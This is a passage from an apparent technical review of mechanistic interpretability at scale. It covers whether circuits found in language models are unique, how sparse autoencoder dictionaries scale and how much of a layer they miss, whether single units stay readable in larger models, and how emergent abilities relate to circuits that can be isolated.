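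The overlap was 0.67, but it fell to 0.03 when Sheng and Fu broke ties between heads at random. Many heads had tied scores, and the software had originally broken ties by taking heads in numerical order in both models, which made the models seem to share much of a circuit. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report how they break ties and how much overlap they would expect by chance.

In their experiments, the size of the circuits was more stable than which components they contained. They ranked three training conditions by the share of the model the circuits used, and the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the search or changed how they represented attention heads. Studies of how circuits grow with model size may therefore be meaningful even if the exact list of components is not, provided they use the same method throughout.

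### Is the shared core the real mechanism?

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue that there is no single mechanism to find. They trained a mask over GPT-2 small's edges to find an IOI circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit favoured the right name on every test prompt. As Chen and colleagues found more circuits, up to 20, the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a circuit with only three edges, and could still find good circuits after removing any one of those edges.

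On this view, an explanation based on one circuit describes one of many ways the model could reach the answer, and disabling that circuit may not remove the behaviour. Bayat Makou and colleagues are more optimistic, because the circuits that looked different in their experiments carried out the same computation and relied on a shared core.

The two results are compatible because an edge can turn up in most searches without being indispensable. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated an ordinary search, so their core consists of edges that ACDC usually selects, whereas Chen and colleagues deliberately looked for circuits that overlap as little as possible.

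It is less clear that the model normally uses both of Chen and colleagues' circuits. A mask trained on thousands of edges might select a circuit that works in isolation but contributes little in the full model. The two circuits also aren't independent backups for each other. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit and left everything else running, accuracy fell to 46%, roughly chance, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. Either the 96 shared edges matter a great deal, or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit.

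Another response is to look for a shared algorithm instead of a shared set of edges. The IOI results support this approach, since the algorithm's steps stay much the same across Pythia sizes while individual heads change. But the XOR networks are evidence that it won't always work, since two different algorithms passed the same causal tests in a single network.

Méloux and colleagues point out that people may not need a unique explanation if the one they have lets them predict and control the model. That is reasonable when the competing explanations make the same predictions. If their predictions differ for unfamiliar inputs or for edits to the model, the choice matters, and more tests on the original prompts may not show which explanation is better.

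### Evidence above 1.4 billion parameters

Repeated searches take a lot of compute. Bayat Makou and colleagues used about 736 GPU-hours on the copying task, and their largest model had 1.4 billion parameters. For larger models, they cite two less direct findings. Franco and colleagues found that IOI prompts with different wording gave different circuits in Gemma-2 2B. Dutta and colleagues found that when Llama-2 7B reasoned step by step, several parallel pathways wrote the same answer, each drawing on a different part of the text.

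The self-repair experiments cover models with up to 12 billion parameters, but they measure how much the rest of a model compensates for damage, not how many complete circuits it contains. In larger models, Gupta and colleagues found less compensation, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found less agreement between repeated circuit searches. If both trends continue, searches could find many interchangeable circuits in a large model that is still easy to damage. None of these studies repeats a circuit search on a model with tens of billions of parameters, so it is unclear whether agreement keeps falling at that size.

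## How many features a large model has, and whether they can be found and read

A model's architecture determines its attention heads and neurons, but there is no list of its features, so researchers must find features before they can trace circuits made of them. A larger model probably has more features to find, because it predicts text better partly by drawing finer distinctions. A small model might manage with one feature for illness, while a larger one could benefit from separate features for measles, flu and the side effects of a particular drug.

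### Limits on storing and computing features

Superposition lets a network represent far more features than it can compute with. In principle, n neurons can represent exponentially many features if few are active at once. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing with features takes many more neurons than representing them.

They studied networks that turn one set of yes-or-no features into another. In the main case, each output depends on a pair of inputs. For example, an output for French recipes is on only when the inputs for French and for recipes are both on. The limit comes from counting the possible sets of pairs:

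1. With 1,000 input features there are 499,500 pairs, so it takes about 19 bits to specify one pair.
2. Specifying 1,000 outputs therefore takes about 19,000 bits. Two networks with the same design and the same parameters compute the same thing, so the parameters must hold at least that much information.
3. At four bits per parameter, that is about 4,700 parameters. A layer that connects n neurons to n others has n² parameters, so n must be at least 69.

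In general, computing m features takes at least on the order of m log m parameters, and n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. This limit holds for any architecture, even if the network makes some errors. Adler and Shavit designed a network that comes close to this limit.

Doubling n quadruples a layer's parameters but slightly less than quadruples the number of features it can compute, so the scaling exponent for this limit is just below 1. A real model may compute far fewer features than the limit, or could compute more if its features follow a regular pattern, because such a pattern takes fewer bits to specify than an arbitrary set of pairs. The formula leaves out constant factors, so it can't predict the number of features in a particular model.

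### How a sparse autoencoder works

To look for features, researchers collect activation vectors from one place in a model and train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary. Each dictionary entry, also called a latent, has one direction. For an activation vector x, the SAE works as follows:

1. The encoder gives each entry a score, fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ). ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, which turns most entries off.
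2. The decoder adds up the entries' directions dᵢ, weighted by their scores, to get the reconstruction x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ.
3. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, and a larger λ gives fewer active entries and a worse reconstruction.

The three clock-face arrows from the superposition example show why the penalty favours separate entries. Arrow B has length 1 and points to 4 o'clock. A dictionary could rebuild B exactly from an entry pointing right, with a score of 0.87, and one pointing down, with a score of 0.5, for a penalty of 1.37λ. A single entry pointing along B would also rebuild it exactly, with a score of 1 and a penalty of λ.

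The researcher chooses the number of entries in a dictionary before training it, so that number is not a count of the model's features. A dictionary that is too small leaves out features, and one that is too large may split a single feature among many entries.

### Up to 34 million entries for Claude 3 Sonnet

The first SAEs for language models worked on small transformers, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, which was Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time.

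The compute for training an SAE is proportional to the number of entries times the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues used smaller trial runs to find the best balance between entries and steps for a given amount of compute. With the best balance, the loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, so each doubling reduced it by about the same percentage. With more compute, the best number of entries grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. The team used these trends to plan the largest run.

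Fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, though the SAE was trained only on text. Another responded to many kinds of errors in computer code, and forcing it on made the model report an error in correct code.

Larger dictionaries had more specific features. The smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. The model could name all of London's boroughs, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

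Whether a concept had its own entry depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training data. Templeton and colleagues checked this with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept had about a 50% chance of having an entry when its frequency was roughly 1 divided by the number of live entries (those that activated at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens).

| Dictionary entries | Live entries | Frequency that gives an even chance of an entry |
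|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 1.0 million | about 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 2.7 million | about 1 in 3 million tokens |
| 34 million | 12 million | about 1 in 12 million tokens |

Suppose a researcher wants an entry for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, or about once in 7,500 books:

1. The dictionary needs about a billion live entries, 83 times as many as the largest one had. If 65% of entries were dead again, it would need 2.9 billion in total.
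2. Templeton and colleagues expect the amount of training data to grow in proportion to the number of features, because an SAE must encounter each feature some minimum number of times. That means about 83 times as much data.
3. Compute is proportional to entries times steps, so it rises by 83 × 83, or about 7,000 times.

The rule is approximate. Some entries that looked dead may only have been rare, since a concept that appears once in 12 million tokens has a 43% chance of being absent from a 10-million-token sample. Templeton and colleagues also tested only concepts with an unambiguous one-word name, so the rule may not hold for concepts like sarcasm. And a concept without its own entry can still be present in the reconstruction. For example, entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" are together enough to identify New York City.

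Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of finding every feature. They expected that finding all the features in every layer with their methods would take much more compute than training the model had.

### Larger models need larger dictionaries

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) compared models of different sizes that share GPT-4's design, up to GPT-4 itself. Its SAEs kept the k highest-scoring entries on each token and set the rest to zero, instead of penalising activity. With k fixed at 32, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size, so this result doesn't give a scaling exponent in parameters.

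A later experiment with open models supports the same conclusion. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained dictionaries of about 32,000 entries on three Qwen3 models, using a layer near the middle of each. The dictionary left 20% of the variation unexplained in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 26% in the 8-billion-parameter one, so a dictionary of the same size described the larger model less completely. These figures measure reconstruction, so they don't show how many of the missing features a person would find meaningful.

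### The part that dictionaries miss

Gao and colleagues trained their largest dictionary, with 16 million entries, on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. Only 7% of its entries were dead. They also fitted a formula to the reconstruction error of dictionaries of many sizes. For k = 32 and n entries, it works out to approximately

error = 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

where an error of 1 means the SAE does no better than always guessing the average activation. The formula gives an error of 0.30 for 16 million entries and 0.25 for a billion. To halve the part that shrinks, a dictionary must be about 70 times larger. The other 0.20 would remain however large the dictionary became. Allowing 128 active entries per token instead of 32 lowers it only to 0.18.

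Researchers call this unexplained remainder dark matter. Koriagin and colleagues found something similar in Llama-3.1 8B, also with 32 active entries. Their best dictionary explained 72% of the variation, and their fitted formula levels off at 76%. Both limits are extrapolations. Gao and colleagues suggest that the remainder could be noise, or structure that a sum of a few directions can't capture. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, mention that missing structure could also come from an enormous number of very rare features.

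Without the missing part, the model predicts text less well. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the 16-million-entry dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same dictionary gets 98.2% on a more common score, which compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score.

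### Features that take up many entries

An SAE represents each feature as a single direction. But some properties may vary along a curve or surface, which researchers call a feature manifold. For example, a model could represent the time of day as a circle, with midnight next to 1 a.m.

Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle. Four dictionary entries were enough to reconstruct the points roughly. Adding more entries, each responding to a shorter arc, kept reducing the loss slightly until there were dozens. In a large dictionary, adding another entry for a common circular feature could therefore reduce the loss more than adding the first entry for a rare feature.

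Their mathematical model has two unknowns, α and β. α describes how quickly features get rarer, with the frequency of the i-th most common feature proportional to i^−(1+α). β describes how quickly extra dictionary entries improve the reconstruction of a manifold, with the error from m entries falling as m^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary's size. If β is smaller, it grows more slowly, in proportion to the dictionary's size raised to the power (1+β)/(1+α). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, a dictionary 10 times larger would find 6.8 times as many features.

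The effect can be much larger. In a simulation with one common manifold and otherwise ordinary features, a dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody has measured α or β for a language model. When they also varied the points' distance from the centre, extra entries soon stopped helping, so manifolds of that shape would take up few entries.

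The results for Claude 3 Sonnet are mildly reassuring, because the same rule relating a dictionary's number of live entries to the concepts it includes fitted all three dictionaries. If manifolds had absorbed a growing share of entries, the largest dictionary should have missed concepts that the rule predicted it would include. Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule reflects Zipf's law, under which the hundredth most common item is one-hundredth as common as the first. If features follow that law, α is close to 0 and manifolds do little harm.

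### Whether the count levels off

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, asked whether feature counts keep rising as dictionaries grow. They used a count of "effective features" that gives less weight to dictionary entries that are rarely or weakly active. The count is e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ and pᵢ is entry i's share of all activity. Four equally active entries count as 4, but if one accounts for 97% of the activity and the others for 1% each, they count as 1.2.

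Bereska and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with dictionaries of increasing size on a network with 64 hidden neurons, which had itself been trained on three small logic tasks. With a penalty λ of 0.1 or more, the feature count levelled off. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept rising at every dictionary size they tested, which they attribute to the SAE splitting single features into smaller and smaller ones. Finding a stable count therefore depended on choosing a suitable penalty.

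Bereska and colleagues also applied the measure to existing SAEs for Pythia-70M. In one MLP layer, about 21,000 entries activated, which came to 5,600 effective features, or 11 for each of the 512 numbers in the layer's output. They warn that such totals depend on the SAE's design and recommend comparing only networks measured in the same way. They didn't compare language models of different sizes.

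Another way to check a dictionary is to train it twice from different random starting points and see which entries appear both times. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, did this at one layer of Gemma 3 4B with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate what an MLP block computes. In a dictionary of 32,000 entries, about 9,800 had a close match in the other run. Making the dictionary 32 times larger, to a million entries, raised that number only to about 22,000.

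Most of the additional entries may be arbitrary, or the layer may have so many real features that two dictionaries pick out different ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski's other results support the first explanation. Entries that matched individual neurons were more likely to reappear, while the others stayed closer to their random starting values and reflected the MLP block's computation less accurately. But many of the others responded to recognisable concepts, so they can't all be meaningless.

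### The cost of collecting activations

An SAE for a large model needs a lot of training data, which can be harder to store than to compute. Koriagin and colleagues tested how much of the data has to be new. They trained each SAE on a layer of Llama-3.1 8B for 1.28 billion tokens, but varied how many different activations they stored and reused. The table shows how many different activations were enough to come within half a percentage point of the best result.

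| Dictionary entries | Different activations needed | Best share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20–40 million | 65.3% |
| 32,000 | 40–80 million | 68.1% |
| 64,000 | 80–160 million | 70.3% |
| 128,000 | 160–320 million | 72.0% |

Each doubling of the dictionary roughly doubled the number of different activations needed, as Templeton and colleagues had expected. Reusing activations usually cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64, but it can't help an SAE learn a feature that never appears in the stored data. The largest dictionary tested is less than a hundredth the size of GPT-4's, so the trend may not continue at that scale.

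The largest open collection of dictionaries is Gemma Scope 2, for Google's Gemma 3 models. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that producing them involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. That is over 20 times the number of parameters in all five sizes of Gemma 3 combined.

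Every model in the collection has the same range of dictionary sizes, from about 16,000 entries to a million, though the largest model has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. If larger models need larger dictionaries, the dictionaries for the 27-billion-parameter model are the least complete. Using large dictionaries also takes a lot of computing power, so Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests dictionaries with 16,000 entries instead of 262,000 for tracing circuits in the larger models. The team also wrote that it had given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

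Goodfire, an interpretability company, has collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a much larger model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains that tens of millions of tokens can be enough to train a useful SAE on a small model, but that a model this large needs billions. At 100 tokens per second, running 3 billion tokens through Kimi would take almost a year.

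Goodfire's engineers instead modified software designed to serve large models to many users at once. They copied the activations to a separate area of the chips' memory so the model could keep running while other processes moved the data to disk. One machine with eight chips processed 14,000 tokens per second, and ten machines finished the job in six hours. The compressed data for a single layer took up about 33 terabytes.

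Goodfire then trained an SAE on this data and used its entries to change the model's reasoning as the model wrote it. The work shows that collecting activations is affordable even for a trillion-parameter model. Goodfire gave examples of what the entries do but didn't report how much of the layer they explain, so it's unclear from this work how complete the dictionary is.

### Whether single units become harder to read

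A dictionary or a list of neurons is useful only if people can work out what each unit responds to. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to measure this for neurons (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, 2023). GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation. It then predicted the neuron's activity on other text from that explanation alone. The score was how closely the prediction matched the neuron's actual activity. Scores tended to be lower for neurons from larger models.

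Gao and colleagues later pointed out that this score can be high even for explanations that are too broad. In an example from Bills and colleagues' work, a unit responds at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but an explanation that covers every use of "stop" scored highly. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their entries become more specific. A fall in scores could also reflect the limits of GPT-4's explanations rather than a loss of meaning in the neurons.

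In vision models, by contrast, people found units no easier to interpret when the model or its training set was larger. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann et al., 2023) tested 767 units from nine models and collected more than 130,000 responses. Participants looked at images that activate a unit strongly or weakly, then picked which of two new images would activate it more. None of the models did better than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the newest ones seemed somewhat worse.

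Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, had earlier conjectured that readability falls and then rises as models become more capable. On his account, very simple models are easy to understand, while moderately capable models have muddled concepts because they can't yet represent the right ones. More capable models have cleaner concepts, closer to those people use. He also thought readability might fall again once models surpassed people and used concepts unfamiliar to humans.

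The bridge and code-error features in Claude 3 Sonnet fit the rising part of this curve, since the features that the same team had found in a one-layer model were much shallower. But this comparison uses selected examples, and the dictionaries differed as well as the models. By contrast, Gao and colleagues wrote that many of their dictionary entries still responded to a mixture of things, especially in GPT-4. Neither result tests the conjecture directly, which would require scoring units from many models of different sizes with a single method.

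Later research has revised the findings on neurons more than those on model size. Templeton and colleagues found that randomly chosen neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet were much less readable than SAE features. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about the units inside MLP blocks, in models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

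Shabalin and Piotrowski's results may explain some of the disagreement. They treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate units. At their highest activations, neurons in Gemma 3 4B were about as readable as transcoder entries. When the test also included weaker activations, the neurons did noticeably worse, because many respond weakly to several unrelated things.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder entries are close copies of single neurons. In late layers, the share of such entries rose from 5.9% in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to 37.1% in the 27-billion-parameter one. They attribute the rise to larger models having more neurons while the transcoders they compared were all the same size, so more of the entries match a neuron. This is a simpler explanation than neurons becoming more meaningful as models grow, which the rise could also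 suggest.

Dictionaries still have a clear advantage for very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases. The best-matching transcoder entry responded most strongly to the right phrase 76% of the time, while neurons in ordinary models almost never did. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, neurons did so 20% of the time.

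Larger models have more units to read, even if each unit stays equally readable. At one minute per entry, a person would need about 100 working years to read the 12 million live entries for one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers therefore rely on other AI models to describe most entries, and any errors in those descriptions carry over into the circuits built from them.

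## Abilities that appear only in larger models, and whether their circuits can be isolated

Researchers can't find the circuit for a task in a model that can't do the task. Many of the circuits described so far perform tasks that models with a few hundred million parameters can already do, while people use large models for what small ones can't do. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. In a typical case, performance stays close to random guessing as models grow, then rises well above it once they pass a certain size. Wei and colleagues listed dozens of examples, including these:

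| Ability | Size at which it appeared |
|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | 13 billion parameters (GPT-3) |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | 175 billion (GPT-3) |
| Beating random guesses on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams | 70 billion (Chinchilla), 175 billion (GPT-3) |
| Solving more maths word problems by writing out the steps | 68 billion (LaMDA) |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 540 billion (PaLM) |

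### All-or-nothing scoring

Some of these jumps may come from how researchers score the answers. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that a model can get steadily better at each token while its score stays near zero, because the test gives credit only for completely correct answers. If a model gets each of L tokens right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^L.

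*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), for example, cites accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% on three-digit addition for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. If every answer has three digits and errors on different digits are independent, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of the accuracy on whole answers.

| Parameters | Whole answers right | Implied accuracy per digit |
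|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The first step roughly doubles the model's size and raises accuracy per digit by about 20 percentage points. The second multiplies the size by 13, which is nearly four doublings, and adds 50 points, so accuracy rises more slowly per doubling. On this reading, the improvement is steady and only looks like a jump because no models of intermediate size were tested.

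Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they used many more test questions, even the smaller models were right more often than chance. They also found that over 92% of the claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, relied on scoring either whether the answer matched exactly or whether the model gave the right option the highest probability.

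Wei and colleagues had already pointed out that abilities also emerge on multiple-choice tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such jumps disappeared for the LaMDA models under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese, the Brier score began to improve only once the model's training loss had fallen below a certain level. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

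The main question for interpretability is whether small models contain a weak version of the circuit that larger models use. If accuracy per digit rises steadily with model size, a model that almost never gets a whole sum right may already have much of the machinery for addition. Researchers can't determine this from scores alone. Krakauer and colleagues argue that researchers should speak of emergence only when they have evidence of new internal representations as well as better performance. Finding circuits is one way to get that evidence.

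### Missing circuits and moving thresholds

If small models have no trace of a circuit, researchers have to look for it in a large one, which takes far more resources. Some circuits need more layers than a small model has, because a layer can use only the outputs of earlier layers. Wei and colleagues suggest that the number of layers a task needs may grow at least in proportion to its number of sequential steps. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty. This emergence is real whatever the scoring method, but the result doesn't show how many everyday abilities have such a limit.

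The size at which an ability appears also depends on how a model is built and trained. PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks that LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion could not do. Wei and colleagues suggest that this may be partly due to better training data. They also describe one team's finding that training models to follow instructions helped only at 68 billion parameters or more, though another team soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design. Researchers who don't have the resources to study a large model can therefore sometimes wait for a smaller one with the same ability.

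Emergence could also make circuits easier to find. If a circuit forms abruptly during training, researchers can compare copies of the model saved just before and just after. Relatively little else will have changed, so they have only a short list of components to examine.

### Success that depends on the random seed

Training a large model is so expensive that researchers usually train only one of each size, so a jump in ability between two sizes could be partly luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add, using 200 random seeds at each size. The seed determines a run's random choices, such as the model's starting parameters. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers and one that did badly.

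As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. Suppose the share is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four sizes. If a researcher trains one model of each size, the most likely outcome is two failures followed by two successes. That looks like a threshold at the third size, even though the success rate rises by the same amount at each step.

Zhao and colleagues also found a real threshold, at a much smaller size. One-layer models never solved the longer sums, regardless of width. Highly successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, though most runs at that depth still failed. The split between successful and unsuccessful runs remained under a continuous score, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't create it.

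Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 language models, then retrained 80 copies on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions in the mixture, the 0.5-billion-parameter copies split into two groups. One scored near zero because it didn't answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. All the 1.5-billion-parameter copies scored around 25% or higher. The split therefore mostly reflected whether a copy had learned to answer with a valid option, which is a much simpler skill than knowing the answers. The copies shared nearly all their starting parameters, so they may vary less than models trained separately from scratch.

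In a third experiment, which bears more directly on circuits, small transformers learned to turn sentences into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fit two rules, a correct one based on grammatical structure and a shortcut based on word order. Three-layer models applied neither rule consistently and scored around 70% on sentences where the rules give different answers. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the shortcut.

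The six-layer models had the same design and kind of training data, yet must contain different circuits for the task. Researchers who compare one small model with one large one may therefore mistake a difference between seeds for an effect of size. However, the larger models applied one rule consistently, which may be easier to explain than the smaller models' mixture of rules.

### Catching a circuit as it forms

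Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, appear within a short window of training, and that the model's ability to learn from its context improves sharply in the same window. This is the best-known example of abrupt formation. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for similar changes in Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They had ten training runs of each size, with different random seeds, and 154 checkpoints from each run.

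Baherwani and colleagues used copying as their main task. The model receives a string, then the same string without its last token, and has to supply that token. They counted a model as having the ability once it gave the correct token the highest probability. All ten runs learned the task at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, while some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied a lot between runs of the same size.

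The probability of the right token stayed very low for much of training, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Baherwani and colleagues used activation patching to look for the cause:

1. They took the first checkpoint that could do the task and the one just before it, and ran both on the same prompt.
2. They replaced one head's attention pattern in the earlier checkpoint with its pattern from the later one. The head now attended to different tokens, but the earlier checkpoint's own parameters still determined what it copied from them.
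3. They repeated this for each head and ranked the heads by how much the right token's probability rose.
4. They patched up to 16 of the top heads together.

Patching the heads into the earlier checkpoint together recovered most of the jump, so that checkpoint could do the task before it would have learned to. No single head was responsible. For copying, the model needed both a head that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the token to be copied. Before the jump, both heads spread their attention roughly evenly.

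Baherwani and colleagues got similar results on three more tasks: completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and IOI. On the Mary and John sentence, one of the heads put much of its attention on "John" before the jump and most of it on "Mary" afterwards, much like a name mover in GPT-2 small. Even with models about the size of GPT-2 small, most runs never learned to complete this sentence correctly, so researchers may have been somewhat lucky that GPT-2 small had an IOI circuit to study.

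The experiment is good evidence that attention patterns were the missing part, but the patch made the ability appear only slightly earlier, because checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step run. By then, the model may have gradually learned everything else the circuit needed. Measuring probability can also make a change look more sudden than it is. With two possible answers, a steady rise in the logit difference from −3 to 3 takes the right answer's probability from 5% to 95%, with the fastest change in the middle.

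The results also depend on the prompt. Models learned to solve different copying prompts at different times in the same training run. In seven runs of the 410-million-parameter model, two copying prompts shared an average of about 6 of their top 16 heads, which is much more than chance would produce but still less than half.

Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial tasks with known solutions to see why attention patterns are hard to learn. In one task, every output bit depended on 3 of 16 earlier bits, and the model had to learn which. The loss stayed flat for long periods and fell suddenly each time the model found the right bits for another output. When the researchers nudged the attention scores towards the right pattern, the model learned almost immediately. The pattern was harder to find with longer inputs and easier with more attention heads. The researchers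 suggest that each head searches separately, so a model with more heads has more chances to find the pattern. This could explain why larger models acquire the same abilities earlier and more reliably.

The largest model in the Pythia experiments has 410 million parameters, about a thirtieth of the size at which GPT-3 began to add three-digit numbers. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are simple and that their findings may not extend to larger models or more complex abilities.

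### When several parts all have to work

An ability can also emerge because it needs several sub-circuits at once, so that steady improvement in each one produces rapid improvement in the ability. Suppose a task needs five sub-circuits, and each is present and working with the same probability, independently of the others. The task then works 3% of the time if that probability is 0.5, 59% if it is 0.9, and 95% if it is 0.99.

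The arithmetic is the same as for a five-digit answer, but a fairer scoring method may not reveal the progress, because a missing early step can ruin the entire output. Researchers would have to test the steps separately or look inside the model. If most abilities emerge this way, small models are more useful for interpretability than one would expect from their scores, because a model that fails for lack of the fifth sub-circuit may still have the other four.

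Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for this pattern in nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They made 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones, such as turning "write" into "WRITING", which combines adding "-ing" with changing to capitals. They recorded when each model first reached a fixed accuracy (for example, 80%) on each task during training.

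Composite tasks usually emerged after their parts. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Copying came first, then other simple operations on text, and multi-step arithmetic came near the end. However, the order was consistent only when Liu and colleagues used fixed accuracy levels, not when they measured progress relative to each model's best score on the task.

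Using a fixed accuracy threshold could produce some of this ordering by itself. If a model does one step correctly 90% of the time and the other 85% of the time, and its errors are independent, it does both correctly only 77% of the time. It would pass 80% on each step before it passed 80% on the combination, whether or not the combined task reuses the same circuits. Liu and colleagues have some evidence from inside the models that the tasks are connected. They extracted a vector from each model's activations to represent each task, and found that tasks with similar vectors improved at similar times. They used this similarity to predict the learning curves of held-out composite tasks, accounting for 68–84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. But similar vectors don't prove that two tasks share components.

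### Skills learned one at a time

Abilities may appear suddenly, but a model's average loss falls smoothly as it grows. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation for both. In their model, a network learns discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. Each quantum is either learned or not, and the network learns the most frequently useful ones first. The loss then follows from three steps:

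1. The k-th most useful quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(1+α), where α is a positive number. Later quanta are therefore useful less often.
2. A network that has learned the first n quanta still does badly on predictions that need a later one. Adding these up gives an avoidable loss proportional to n^−α.
3. If every quantum takes the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the number of parameters N, so the avoidable loss falls as N^−α.

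The smooth curve then averages a huge number of small jumps. Michaud and colleagues confirmed this in networks trained on 500 artificial subtasks. Each subtask went from unsolved to solved at a particular network size, while the average loss fell smoothly as the networks grew.

Michaud and colleagues write that if the quantization model is right, "understanding a network reduces to enumerating its quanta". Under this model, the number of quanta grows in proportion to the number of parameters (a scaling exponent of 1), so a network ten times larger has ten times as many quanta to explain. This assumes that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, which nobody has measured in a language model.

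The list could still be very long, and explaining only the common skills would leave many predictions unexplained. Michaud and colleagues used Pythia's loss to estimate α at about 0.08. With that value, the formula in step 1 implies that the thousand most useful quanta cover about 46% of predictions, the first million about 70%, and the first billion about 83%.

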